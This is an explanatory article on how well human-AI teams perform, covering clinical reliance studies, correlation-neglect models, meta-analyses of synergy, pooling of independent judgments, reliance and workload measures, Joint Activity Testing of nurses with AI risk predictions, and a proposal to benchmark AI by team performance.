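Studies that compare people only with their own unaided performance can miss this. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) plots two rates for each specialist: the share of wrong first diagnoses the specialist corrected after seeing the AI's advice, and the share of right ones the specialist changed to wrong ones. It treats the difference as the net benefit. In the 100-scan example, the rates are 30% (6 of 20) and 5% (4 of 80), a net benefit of 25 percentage points. But the doctor's accuracy rises by only two points, because the doctor started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones. The measure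 also leaves out the AI's accuracy, so it cannot detect synergy.

### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues counted the reliance patterns in seven clinical studies, all of which asked clinicians for their own answer first. The percentages in the table are calculated from those counts.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team | AI errors fixed | Right AI answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
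| Knee injuries on MRI scans | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 203 | 249 |
| Heart rhythms on ECGs | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% | 72 | 102 |
| Possible bleeding on colonoscopy videos | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% | 414 | 702 |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% | 339 | 360 |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% | 546 | 360 |
| Growths in the large bowel | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 1,199 | 424 |
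| Spinal fractures on X-rays | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% | 55 | 25 |

All seven teams beat the clinicians alone, but only the last three achieved synergy, and only in those three were clinicians more accurate than the AI. The X-ray study had the largest gain, even though clinicians overturned an answer that both they and the AI had right 16 times and found the right answer after both had missed it only 10 times. The gains from cases where the clinicians and the AI disagreed outweighed this net loss of six correct answers.

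Campagner and colleagues' counts suggest that clinicians in the four failures were still correcting the AI but rejecting a lot of its good advice. When the clinicians were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 85% to 91% of the time. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they accepted its advice only 16% to 41% of the time. Because the AI was better, it gave them more good advice to reject. Campagner and colleagues instead describe the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a much better AI leads people to rely on it too heavily and stop correcting it.

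These clinicians had already committed to an answer before seeing the AI's advice, and most of their losses came from sticking to that answer. Slowing them down or hiding the advice until they had thought longer might make this worse. Designers could use those measures if the problem were that clinicians had stopped correcting the AI.

The comparison between studies is observational, and five of the seven used a simulated AI, with advice prepared by the researchers. The other two, on X-rays and on growths in the large bowel, used a real AI. In both, the teams achieved synergy and the clinicians accepted more than three-quarters of the correct advice that contradicted them. Real advice may be easier to judge than simulated advice, but the tasks and the clinicians also differed.

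### Counting the same evidence twice

People may also respond badly to an AI's agreement or disagreement because they misjudge how much new evidence its advice contains. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (February 2026) models a person who estimates a quantity with an AI's help. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026) extends that model to decisions with two possible answers.

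In both models, knowledge is a collection of clues. Someone with more clues makes a more precise estimate, where precision is one divided by the variance of the estimate's error. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If the AI uses ten clues and the person knows seven of them, λ is 0.7. The person may treat the AI's advice as independent evidence and so count the shared clues twice, an error called correlation neglect.

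In an example from the February paper, one patient in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of the patients who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who do not. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is about 6.5%. If both do, and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%. But if both flagged the patient because of the same shadow on the same X-ray, the second flag adds no information and the chance is still about 6.5%. A doctor who ignored this correlation would believe the chance was 83.1% and might begin treatment.

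Let *p* be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, *h* the precision of the person's evidence and *a* that of the AI's evidence. With *S* = *p* + *h* + *a*, the average squared error of a person who neglects the correlation is

1/*S* + 2λ*a*/*S*²

The first term is the error the person would have if all the AI's clues were new, and the second is the penalty for overlap. When the AI is weak, adding its advice lowers the first term by about *a*/*S*² and raises the second by about 2λ*a*/*S*². A weak AI therefore helps if λ is below one half and hurts if λ is above it.

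The November model adds trust, β, which is the weight the person gives to the AI's evidence. A β of 1 means full weight and 0.5 means half. For a person who neglects the overlap entirely, the chance of a correct decision is

Φ( (*h* + β*a*) / √(2(*h* + β²*a* + 2βλ*a*)) )

Here *h* and *a* measure how informative each side's evidence is, and Φ converts the ratio into a probability using the normal distribution. The top of the fraction is the strength of the combined evidence, and the bottom is its noise. The term 2βλ*a* is the extra noise from double-counting. The table applies the formula to a person who is right 76.0% of the time when working alone and already has 90% of the AI's clues.

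| AI alone | Person with advice, full trust | Person with advice, half trust |
|---|---|---|
| 58.8% | 75.4% | 75.9% |
| 65.1% | 75.1% | 75.8% |
| 72.3% | 75.8% | 76.1% |
| 76.0% | 76.6% | 76.5% |
| 77.1% | 76.9% | 76.7% |

From the first row to the second, the AI becomes more accurate, but the person who fully trusts it becomes less accurate. The better AI contributes more evidence, but the person already had nine-tenths of it and so double-counts more. Half trust reduces the damage, and in the third row it turns a small loss into a small gain. Once the AI is as good as the person, distrusting it loses more accuracy than it preserves. In the last row, the AI alone does best.

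These effects are small. In this model, a person who gives the AI full weight loses at most about 1.4 percentage points compared with working alone, however large the overlap. Correlation neglect can explain why weak advice sometimes does slight harm, but not why some teams score many points below a strong AI.

A person who allowed correctly for the overlap would never do worse than either member alone, so in both models the failures come from how people use the advice. If people don't get better at using it, a sufficiently capable AI eventually does better without them. Improving the AI doesn't by itself reduce the overlap, because an AI that gathers more clues from the same sources picks up clues the person already has and clues they lack in about the same proportion. New kinds of data can change that proportion, and both papers recommend training AI to predict what people miss.

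Kong and colleagues tested their model on ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers gave an answer, consulted one of two language models from 2024, and answered again. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
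| Person with AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| Estimated overlap with the person's clues | 7% | 13% |

Across both groups, accuracy rose from 61.2% without AI to 82.4% with it. The team did worse than GPT-4o alone, and its small lead over Llama could be due to chance.

Double-counting does not explain the shortfall with GPT-4o. Workers gave the AI's evidence only about 29% of the weight it deserved. At that level of trust, the model predicts that advice will do harm only if overlap exceeds about 86%, far above either estimate. The data also ruled out workers ignoring overlap completely, but did not establish how much they noticed. Overlap was highest in mathematics, at about 20%, and close to zero in moral reasoning.

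The workers' main mistake was trusting GPT-4o too little, as they followed it in only 70% of disagreements. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and GPT-4o's usual accuracy on the question. The rule followed GPT-4o in about 92% of disagreements and raised the team's accuracy to 87.7%, still just below GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the same rule scored 1.4 points lower than the workers. The workers could read the AI's reasoning, which the rule didn't use, and this apparently helped them spot the weaker model's mistakes. Telling people to trust AI more is therefore good advice only for some AI systems.

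The case for distrust is stronger when experts and AI look at the same evidence, such as the same X-ray. Nobody has yet applied this method in that setting, although Kong and colleagues say it would work with existing data from radiologists.

### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis combines many experiments to estimate an average effect. Vaccaro and colleagues published one on human-AI teams in 2024 and another, *AutoAnalysis*, on generative AI in 2026. The two share almost no studies, but both found that, on average, teams did better than humans alone (augmentation) but not better than the best of the human or the AI alone (synergy).

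Experiments measure performance in different units, such as accuracy, speed or marks for an essay. To compare them, both meta-analyses use Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for experiments with few participants. The standard deviation measures how much scores vary within the groups. If exam scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.64 means a difference of 6.4 points.

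| | 2024 meta-analysis | *AutoAnalysis* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Mostly predictive | Generative |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Augmentation: team compared with people alone | *g* = 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | *g* = 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effects behind the augmentation estimate | 370 | 1,955 |
| Synergy: team compared with the better of people and AI | *g* = −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | *g* = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
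| Effects behind the synergy estimate | 370 | 171 |

The brackets show 95% confidence intervals. The 2024 analysis includes 370 effects from 106 experiments, many of which tested several versions of a team.

The averages hide large differences between experiments, so Vaccaro and colleagues looked for moderators, features that go with larger or smaller effects. In their 2024 analysis, the most important moderator was whether people or the AI did better alone. The estimate for synergy was +0.46 when people did better and −0.54 when the AI did. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The experiments with fake hotel reviews and bird images fit this explanation, since people did worse than the AI on the reviews and better on the birds.

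Part of the difference also comes from the choice of baseline. When people are better alone, a team achieves synergy by beating them, which most teams do, but when the AI is better, the team has to beat the AI's higher score. This is also why the three successes among the seven clinical studies were the ones with stronger clinicians.

The newer experiments do not clearly repeat the pattern. With generative AI, teams beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when people were stronger. When people are stronger, synergy only requires the team to beat people alone, so having stronger people may no longer be enough to produce it.

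The 2024 estimate for synergy also depended on the type of task. It was −0.27 when people chose between fixed options and +0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The second estimate is based on only 34 effects and the true value could be zero, but the difference between the two estimates is statistically significant. Most high-stakes decisions in hospitals and fraud departments are choices between fixed options.

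In the 2024 analysis, showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference to either measure. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with more augmentation, and teams that divided the work, for example by giving people and AI different sub-tasks, showed more augmentation and synergy. The three experiments with separate sub-tasks in the 2024 analysis averaged +0.22, but this was too uncertain to support a conclusion. The newer result makes division of labour more promising, but these comparisons are between different experiments, and researchers who divide the work may also choose tasks that suit a team.

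Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, think researchers focus too narrowly on explanations, trust and interfaces. They argue that synergy also depends on the organisation, how people make the decision, and what information the human and the AI can each obtain. They list things to consider when designing a team, but have not tested whether following the list produces synergy.

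Both meta-analyses have limits that affect how widely their averages apply. The 2024 analysis included only experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, so it left out tasks that neither could do alone. The 2026 analysis dropped the requirement to test the AI alone, so fewer than one in ten of its effects can be used to measure synergy. Those 171 effects come from 54 experiments, and researchers who test the AI alone may study different tasks from those who don't. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outlying experiments, the estimate shrank from −0.35 to −0.20 but stayed negative.

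The augmentation estimate may be somewhat too high. Smaller experiments in the 2026 analysis reported larger gains, which can happen when researchers leave disappointing small studies unpublished. The synergy estimates may be slightly too low, because the baseline is the higher of two measured scores, and the higher score is more likely to have benefited from luck. This second bias matters most in small experiments where people and AI are about equally good.

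AI agents did most of the work in the 2026 analysis, screening 15,495 records, reading the promising papers and extracting the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI from another company checked a further 30. The second AI agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions about full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. These checks make gross errors unlikely, but both AIs could make the same mistakes.

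Neither average predicts how a particular team will do. In the 2024 analysis, about 98% of the variation in the synergy results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. Many participants were online workers or students, but a hospital's choice depends on its own doctors, software and patients.

### Pooling independent judgments

People and AI can also produce a joint decision without either seeing the other's answer. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested this on 2,133 written descriptions of patients. They combined 40,762 diagnoses from doctors and trainee doctors with answers from five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Each doctor could list several possible diagnoses in order, and each model gave five.

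A computer first matched different names for the same disease. It then gave each diagnosis one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. It weighted each source's points according to how accurate that source had been on other cases, and added them up.

Suppose a doctor lists pneumonia and then a blood clot in the lung. One model lists heart failure and then a clot, and another lists asthma and then a clot. The three lists have equal weight, and a diagnosis gets one point for first place and half a point for second. Pneumonia, heart failure and asthma get one point each, while the clot gets one and a half, so it ranks first in the combined list despite being second on all three.

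Mixed groups of doctors and models were more accurate than doctors alone, models alone, or groups of only doctors or only models. This synergy occurred even though four of the five models beat the average doctor. Adding one doctor to a model improved its results because the two tended to miss different diagnoses. A doctor had listed the right diagnosis 30% to 38% of the time when a model left it out, and a model had listed it 31% to 51% of the time when a doctor left it out.

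A doctor and a model were also less likely to make the same wrong diagnosis than two models were, so wrong answers were spread over many diseases while right ones added up. This works best when there are many possible answers, because with only two, everyone who is wrong gives the same answer. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* notes that the advantage applies particularly to open-ended questions rather than to yes-or-no decisions.

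The study simulated the groups by combining answers that doctors had given separately. It used written cases, chosen partly for their teaching value, which may have left more room for improvement than ordinary patients would. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and adding a doctor helped the best of them least. Researchers don't yet know whether adding a doctor still helps the much stronger models of late 2026, but they could find out by repeating the analysis.

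Pooling differs from advising in how it settles disagreements. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. In its pooling method, a person and an AI answer independently. Their answer stands if they agree; otherwise, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, decides between them.

Berger and colleagues applied this rule to ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, including diagnoses of skin cancer, judgments about fake videos and predictions of rearrest. Pooling was more accurate than advice in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points (about 4.5 on average). The table shows the results when the first person and the AI disagreed.

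| | Share of all cases | Final answer right with advice | Final answer right with a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, first person right | 13% | 80% | 47% |

When an AI advises a person, that person has to settle any disagreement between the AI's answer and their own. People mostly kept their first answer, whether it was right or wrong. When a second person settled the disagreement instead, they had no answer of their own to defend and sided with the AI more often. This corrected more errors than it introduced because the AI was right in most disagreements.

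At these rates, disagreements in every 100 cases would produce about 17.5 right answers with advice and 21 with a second person. Following the AI every time would also produce 21. On these averages, pooling removes most of the disadvantage of advice without clearly beating the AI. Pooling narrowed the gap in datasets where advised people did worse than the AI alone, and increased their lead in datasets where they did better.

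The 100-scan example shows why the gain is smaller than theory suggests. If everyone's errors were independent, the doctor and the AI would both be right in 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of cases. Having a second doctor, also 80% accurate, settle their disagreements would add 9.6 percentage points from cases where only the first doctor was right and 13.6 from cases where only the AI was. The total would be 91.2%, compared with 85% for the AI alone. But doctors often misread the same scans. With the second person's actual rates from Berger and colleagues' datasets, the team would get about 85 scans right, the same as the AI.

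The second person also costs money. The first person and the AI disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so pooling used more human labour than advice did, which may explain part of its advantage. Pooling suits a screening clinic better than an emergency, where there may be no time to ask a colleague.

The benefit of pooling depends on the ability of the person who breaks the tie. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, pooling beat advice when this second person had average or high ability, but not when they were in the weakest third. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the most experienced staff for this role, since they would see only the disputed cases. This resembles a routing rule that uses disagreement instead of low confidence as its signal.

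Pooling also fails when people are bad at the task. In one dataset of hotel reviews, the AI identified fakes with 87% accuracy and people with 51%. Three of the versions in which the AI explained its advice did better than pooling, because a second person's answer was little better than chance. If errors were independent, the pooled answer would be right about 69% of the time, far less often than the AI alone.

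In all ten datasets, Berger and colleagues paired people after they had answered, so nobody knew that their answer would settle a dispute. A doctor who knows that a colleague and an AI disagree might look more carefully, or might assume that the AI is right. Only a trial in which people knowingly settle such disputes can show which.

Pooling people's answers can work even when they have all seen the AI's advice. In an experiment on cancer diagnosis, *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) found that people who had AI help while making their diagnoses were more accurate than people without it, and their remaining errors were less alike. Taking a majority vote also raised their accuracy more. Without AI, a vote raised accuracy only from 67.8% to 70.5%, but it would have reached 75.6% if people's errors had been independent. People probably shared misconceptions that the AI corrected. In other settings,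 advice could make everyone repeat the AI's mistakes, which would leave a vote with little to correct. An organisation that can get several opinions per case should therefore test votes both among people who have seen the AI's advice and among people who have not.

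## What to measure in a team

An organisation comparing votes, advice and deferral has to measure how well each works. The AI's own accuracy is the easiest measure to get, because developers can calculate it from old records, but it leaves out the people and the place where they work. The National Academies committee gives the example of a program that detected diabetic eye disease about as accurately as specialists under controlled conditions, but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. In a study of those clinics published in 2020, Emma Beede and colleagues found that poor lighting produced photographs the program rejected, and that slow internet connections delayed the results.

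Accuracy also doesn't show what people do about the AI's errors. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024) points out that many military systems depend on a person to fix the machine's mistakes, yet testers rarely check whether people do so. They also tend to overlook the chance that a person will overrule the machine when it is right.

A team's average score covers the people as well as the AI, but it weights every error equally, and in high-stakes work a few errors do most of the harm.

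### Weighting errors by cost

Suppose a hospital tests an early-warning score on 10,000 patients. The score is helpful for 9,900 of them, but it wrongly shows a low risk for the other 100, who are about to collapse.

| | Routine patients | Emergencies the score misses | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Nurses right without the score | 8,910 (90%) | 90 (90%) | 9,000 (90%) |
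| Nurses right with the score | 9,207 (93%) | 30 (30%) | 9,237 (92.4%) |

Average accuracy rises by 2.4 percentage points, but the nurses now miss 70 of the 100 emergencies instead of 10. A mistake about a routine patient might count as 1 unit of harm if it leads only to a needless check, and a missed emergency might count as 20. Total harm then rises by 76%, from 990 + 20 × 10 = 1,190 units to 693 + 20 × 70 = 2,093.

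Doctors might reasonably disagree about the figure of 20. But the score prevents 297 needless checks and causes 60 missed emergencies, so it does more harm than good if a missed emergency is worse than about five needless checks (297 ÷ 60). Testers who can't agree on how much worse a missed emergency is can report this break-even figure and let the hospital judge whether the true figure is higher or lower.

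Total cost is still a kind of average, so enough small gains can outweigh any loss. A hospital that considers some losses unacceptable therefore needs a separate limit for them. The National Academies committee distinguishes a measure, which is a scale, from a metric, which is a threshold on that scale. Here the measure could be the share of emergencies missed, and the metric could be a maximum of 10%, chosen before the test. Testers would also have to look for emergencies that the score misses, because 200 randomly chosen patients would include only about two.

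### Appropriate reliance

Outcomes show that a team did badly without showing why. Measures of reliance help by comparing a person's first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common ones. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. The weight of advice is used for numerical estimates, and is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance they could have moved:

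weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

A doctor who puts a patient's risk at 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 80%, and settles on 60% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right, so a high value could mean good judgment or over-reliance.

In 2023 Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures that do take account of it. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the definitions:

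- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** covers the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which the person's final answer was right.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** covers the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person's final answer was still right.

In the earlier example of 100 scans, the doctor accepted 6 of the AI's 15 correct suggestions and resisted 6 of its 10 wrong ones, so RAIR was 40% and RSR was 60%. If nobody changes an answer on which they and the AI agree, the team's score follows from these two numbers:

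T = H + RAIR × (share of cases only the AI had right) − (1 − RSR) × (share only the person had right)

For the scans, this gives 80 + 0.4 × 15 − 0.4 × 10 = 82. The outcome can therefore be calculated directly from these measures, which is not possible with questionnaire scores.

RAIR and RSR together also show whether the doctor could tell good advice from bad. The doctor accepted 40% of the correct suggestions and 40% of the wrong ones, as someone choosing at random would. Random acceptance makes the two measures add up to 100%, so only a higher total is a sign of judgment. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who received advice had a RAIR of 34% and an RSR of 80%, a total of 114%.

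Some studies measure "appropriate reliance" as the share of all cases in which people followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice. This share can rise even if people's judgment doesn't improve. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of cases, and a new explanation makes people 5 percentage points more likely to follow its advice, whether right or wrong. In every 100 cases, they follow correct advice four more times and wrong advice once more, so the share rises by three percentage points.

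*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with an AI that drew on several kinds of data. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no sign that they helped participants tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

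Explanations can move the two measures in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples led to higher RAIR than explanations listing the features behind the AI's answer, but lower RSR than no explanation at all. A single score could have hidden this trade-off, though the effect sizes are very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 1.0% to 24.6% for the fall in RSR.

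According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the pair of measures is high enough for synergy. The level required rises with the AI's accuracy, so behaviour that is appropriate with one AI can be inappropriate with a more accurate one.

The two measures have faults too. They require people to answer before seeing the advice, a design that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* found in 20 of the 22 studies it reviewed. The results may therefore not apply to nurses who see a risk score as soon as they log in. Each measure also uses only some of the disagreements. The doctor's RSR comes from ten scans, so one different decision would have moved it by ten points. Finally, 20 of the 22 studies tested novices, whose reliance may be a poor guide to a specialist's.

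### Awareness, workload and trust

A person monitoring an autopilot may go hours without any advice to accept or reject, so researchers try to measure the person's state of mind by testing it or asking about it.

The best-known test of situation awareness is Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. The researcher stops a simulation at unexpected moments, blanks the screens and asks the operator about what is happening. An air traffic controller might have to say where the aircraft are, which are off course, and which will come too close together in the next few minutes. The researcher then checks the answers against the simulator's records.

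The test requires stopping the action, which is possible in a simulator but not on a ward. It also penalises people for forgetting details they could normally look up, and its questions may teach participants what to watch. Alternatively, researchers can ask questions while the work continues and the screens stay on, and record how long people take to answer. Endsley, who invented one of these tests, found in a 2021 review that both kinds predict performance. Asking people to rate their own awareness is easier, but her 2020 meta-analysis found that such ratings often diverge from the test results, which is unsurprising because people can't report what they have failed to notice.

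Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate its mental, physical and time demands, their effort, their frustration and how well they think they did. In the original version, they also compare the six items in pairs to decide how much each should count, but many researchers skip this step and average the six ratings.

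These ratings record opinions about effort from memory, so a frightening last five minutes may distort the rating of an otherwise quiet shift. A low score may mean either that the AI has taken over tedious work or that the person has stopped paying attention, which is a danger in monitoring jobs. A high score can be a warning, because people often keep up their performance by working harder until they no longer can. Researchers can test for this by adding a small second task, such as pressing a button when a light comes on. Slower responses suggest that the person has little capacity left for an emergency, though the extra task itself uses some of that capacity.

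Trust questionnaires have the weakest connection to outcomes. In a widely used one, published in 2000 by Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury, people rate 12 statements about a system, such as that it is deceptive or dependable, from 1 to 7. The negative statements come first, and in 2019 Robert Gutzwiller and colleagues reported that this order can bias the answers. Many competing scales now exist, and the National Academies committee concluded that researchers still had to establish how reliable and valid they are.

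Even an accurate trust score would be hard to use. High trust is good if the AI deserves it and dangerous if it doesn't, and people may have to rely on a system they distrust. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI more did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425. Their answers therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice, and only about 7% of the variation in whether they used the AI's explanations. People who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the AI less.

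Opinions about results can also be wrong. In a 2025 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. A hospital that asked its staff whether a new system saved time could get a similarly wrong answer. Having people predict what an AI will do in a given situation is a better test of whether they understand it than asking their opinion, because the prediction can be checked.

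Questionnaires are still useful. Nurses who dislike a system may stop using it, and designers can learn from their complaints what to fix. But a rise in trust or satisfaction is not evidence that patients are safer.

### Communication and recovery

When team members exchange information, software can record who contacted whom and when, without interrupting anyone. Researchers analyse these patterns more often than the content of the messages. One measure, the anticipation ratio, divides the number of times members pass on information by the number of times they ask for it. A high ratio suggests that people get what they need before they ask.

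The National Academies committee describes a 2018 study by Nathan McNeese and colleagues in which an AI teammate volunteered less information than human teammates did. Over time the people volunteered less too, and the team coordinated less well. A falling ratio could therefore be an early sign that results will get worse. But an agent that sends constant updates would also score well, even if people missed the important message among them.

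To measure recovery, testers make the AI fail in a simulator and time how long people take to notice, take over and bring the situation back within safe limits. This comes closest to what matters in an emergency, but the average recovery time, which is the usual summary, can mislead. Suppose eight of ten crews recover, in 20 seconds on average, and the other two never do. The average leaves out the two failures, and it would improve if the slowest of the eight crews had also failed. The share of crews that recover before a deadline, such as the moment an overloaded power line disconnects, avoids this problem because it counts every crew.

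Testers can time recovery only from failures they have thought of. Resilience, the ability to cope with disruptions that nobody planned for, is harder to measure. Jamie Gorman and colleagues have tried tracking how the people and machines in a team behave before, during and after a disturbance. In 2022, the National Academies committee judged such methods promising but still at an early stage.

### Joint Activity Testing

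Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University developed Joint Activity Testing in 2020 to find the conditions under which a team breaks down. By October 2021 their laboratory had used it in four fields, according to Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing*.

The tester chooses cases that range from easy to very hard, and people work through them with and without the AI. The tester then plots the team's performance against the difficulty of the cases. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, a page that promotes the method to companies, calls this a Joint Performance Graph. A gentle downward slope means that the team copes with harder cases, while a sudden drop means that it is brittle. Where the line for people with the AI falls below the line for people without it, the AI is making performance worse.

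Difficulty can come from the case or from the AI. A patient with confusing symptoms is hard for anyone to diagnose, while a simple case can become hard if the AI's prediction is badly wrong. Plotting the team's performance against the quality of the AI's predictions shows how much bad predictions affect the team.

The laboratory's biggest test of this is *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, which *npj Digital Medicine* published in June 2025. Most of the group's earlier projects had 20 to 30 participants, but this one had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each of them judged ten historical intensive-care cases, as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, and worked under four conditions:

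- no AI
- an AI prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- AI annotations that highlighted the relevant data
- both the prediction and the annotations

In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Morey, Rayo and Woods describe a study in which good performance meant showing high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for the others. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones.

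Performance can fall by more than 100% if it is measured as the gap between the average ratings for emergencies and for other patients. Suppose that, without AI, participants rate emergencies three points higher on average. Accurate predictions would widen the gap to between 4.6 and 5 points. A fall of 100% would close the gap, and a fall of 120% would leave participants slightly more worried about the safe patients than about the emergencies.

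An average could easily have hidden this. The midpoints of the two ranges are a gain of 60% and a loss of 108%. If nine predictions in ten produced that gain and one produced that loss, the average change would be 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 108, a gain of about 43%. No hospital would knowingly buy a system that gave misleading predictions a third of the time, but the average would stay positive until about 36% of them were misleading.

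The highlighted data barely changed the results when participants could also see a prediction. Rayo says in Ohio State University's account that the prediction, a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". Without a prediction, the highlighted data had a similar but weaker effect, helping when the AI was right and hurting when it was wrong. Participants did not reliably recognise which predictions were misleading, even in cases that nurses found easy without AI.

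In the CONCERN trial, fewer patients died where staff saw an AI risk score. That finding is compatible with these results because the trial measured the overall effect across tens of thousands of real hospital stays. Nurses could have done better overall but worse with the patients whose score was wrong, and only a separate analysis of those patients could show whether that happened.

The nurse study has several limits:

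- Most participants were undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how professionals differ. The analysis did allow for clinical experience, and Morey and colleagues argue that experience does not reliably predict who recovers from an AI's mistakes.
- The researchers chose the ten cases to cover good, mediocre and poor predictions. The results show how people react to each, but not how often a ward would see a misleading one.
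- Participants gave a rating from a screen. A real nurse could go to the bedside, ask a colleague or wait for the next reading, and any of these might expose the error.
- The researchers built the tools themselves to represent ones that hospitals use, and a less prominent display than the red bar might have had less influence.

Because of these limits, the exact percentages are a poor guide to any particular hospital. The direction of the effect is more certain because it is consistent with the experiments on automation bias.

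Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, describe a more ambitious purpose of the method, which is to use the graphs to predict what happens outside the tested cases. Ten cases can reveal a steep decline, but not what happens in a kind of failure unlike any of them. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review by other researchers, calls the group's work promising but "not yet definitive".

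Morey and colleagues draw two minimum requirements from the study, which Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) summarises. Organisations should test people and AI together, and they should include cases on which the AI does well, moderately and badly. The group also warns against only patching the failures a test reveals, since any test misses some failures and a patch can introduce new ones. They would rather help people notice and recover from errors nobody predicted. One of their design principles is that a machine should show people where it doesn't match the real world, even when it can't detect the mismatch itself. Showing the original data beside the prediction is one way to do this, but participants in the nurse study had that data and still followed the prediction.

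The method also takes planning, expertise and much more time than running an algorithm on old records. The group is building software to reduce this work, so that developers can test a prototype early enough to change it.

### Team performance as a standard benchmark

At ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, Kulveit and colleagues went further in 2026 and argued that team performance should be a standard benchmark for AI in general. Researchers usually consider a task solved when an AI working alone beats people working alone. Kulveit and colleagues argue that because developers compete on benchmarks, this standard steers them towards replacing workers and away from skills that make an AI a good partner, such as asking clarifying questions, admitting uncertainty and helping people learn.

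Testing an AI alone can also miss dangers. When developers test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, they need to know what a person could do with its help, so this is a test of a human-AI team. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Bansal and colleagues' work as evidence that the most accurate AI may not be the best teammate. That evidence is mixed, because training for teamwork usually raised the team's expected points on real data, but the gains varied and did not carry over to the points the team actually earned.

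They propose three tiers of evaluation:

| Tier | What developers test | When they use it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The AI alone | To screen basic abilities | Low |
| 2 | The AI with a substitute for people, such as a simulated user | To compare designs quickly | Moderate |
| 3 | The AI with real participants | Before deployment, or to set a baseline in a new field | High |

The measures fall into three groups. The first covers the work, including its quality, the time it takes and how stable performance is when conditions change. The second covers the effects on people, such as learning, mental effort, appropriate reliance and a sense of control. The third covers how well the members work together, including how much communication they need and how they recover from misunderstandings. Testers would choose measures to suit the job. For an AI that gives advice, they would emphasise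 whether people override it at the right times. For an AI that people monitor, they would emphasise whether the people monitoring it detect errors and stay attentive.

The most obvious objection to testing teams is that researchers would need ethical approval, participants and time, while a model alone can answer a fixed set of questions in minutes. Kulveit and colleagues reply that laboratories could share platforms and recruit participants through outside companies, as drug developers already do for clinical trials.

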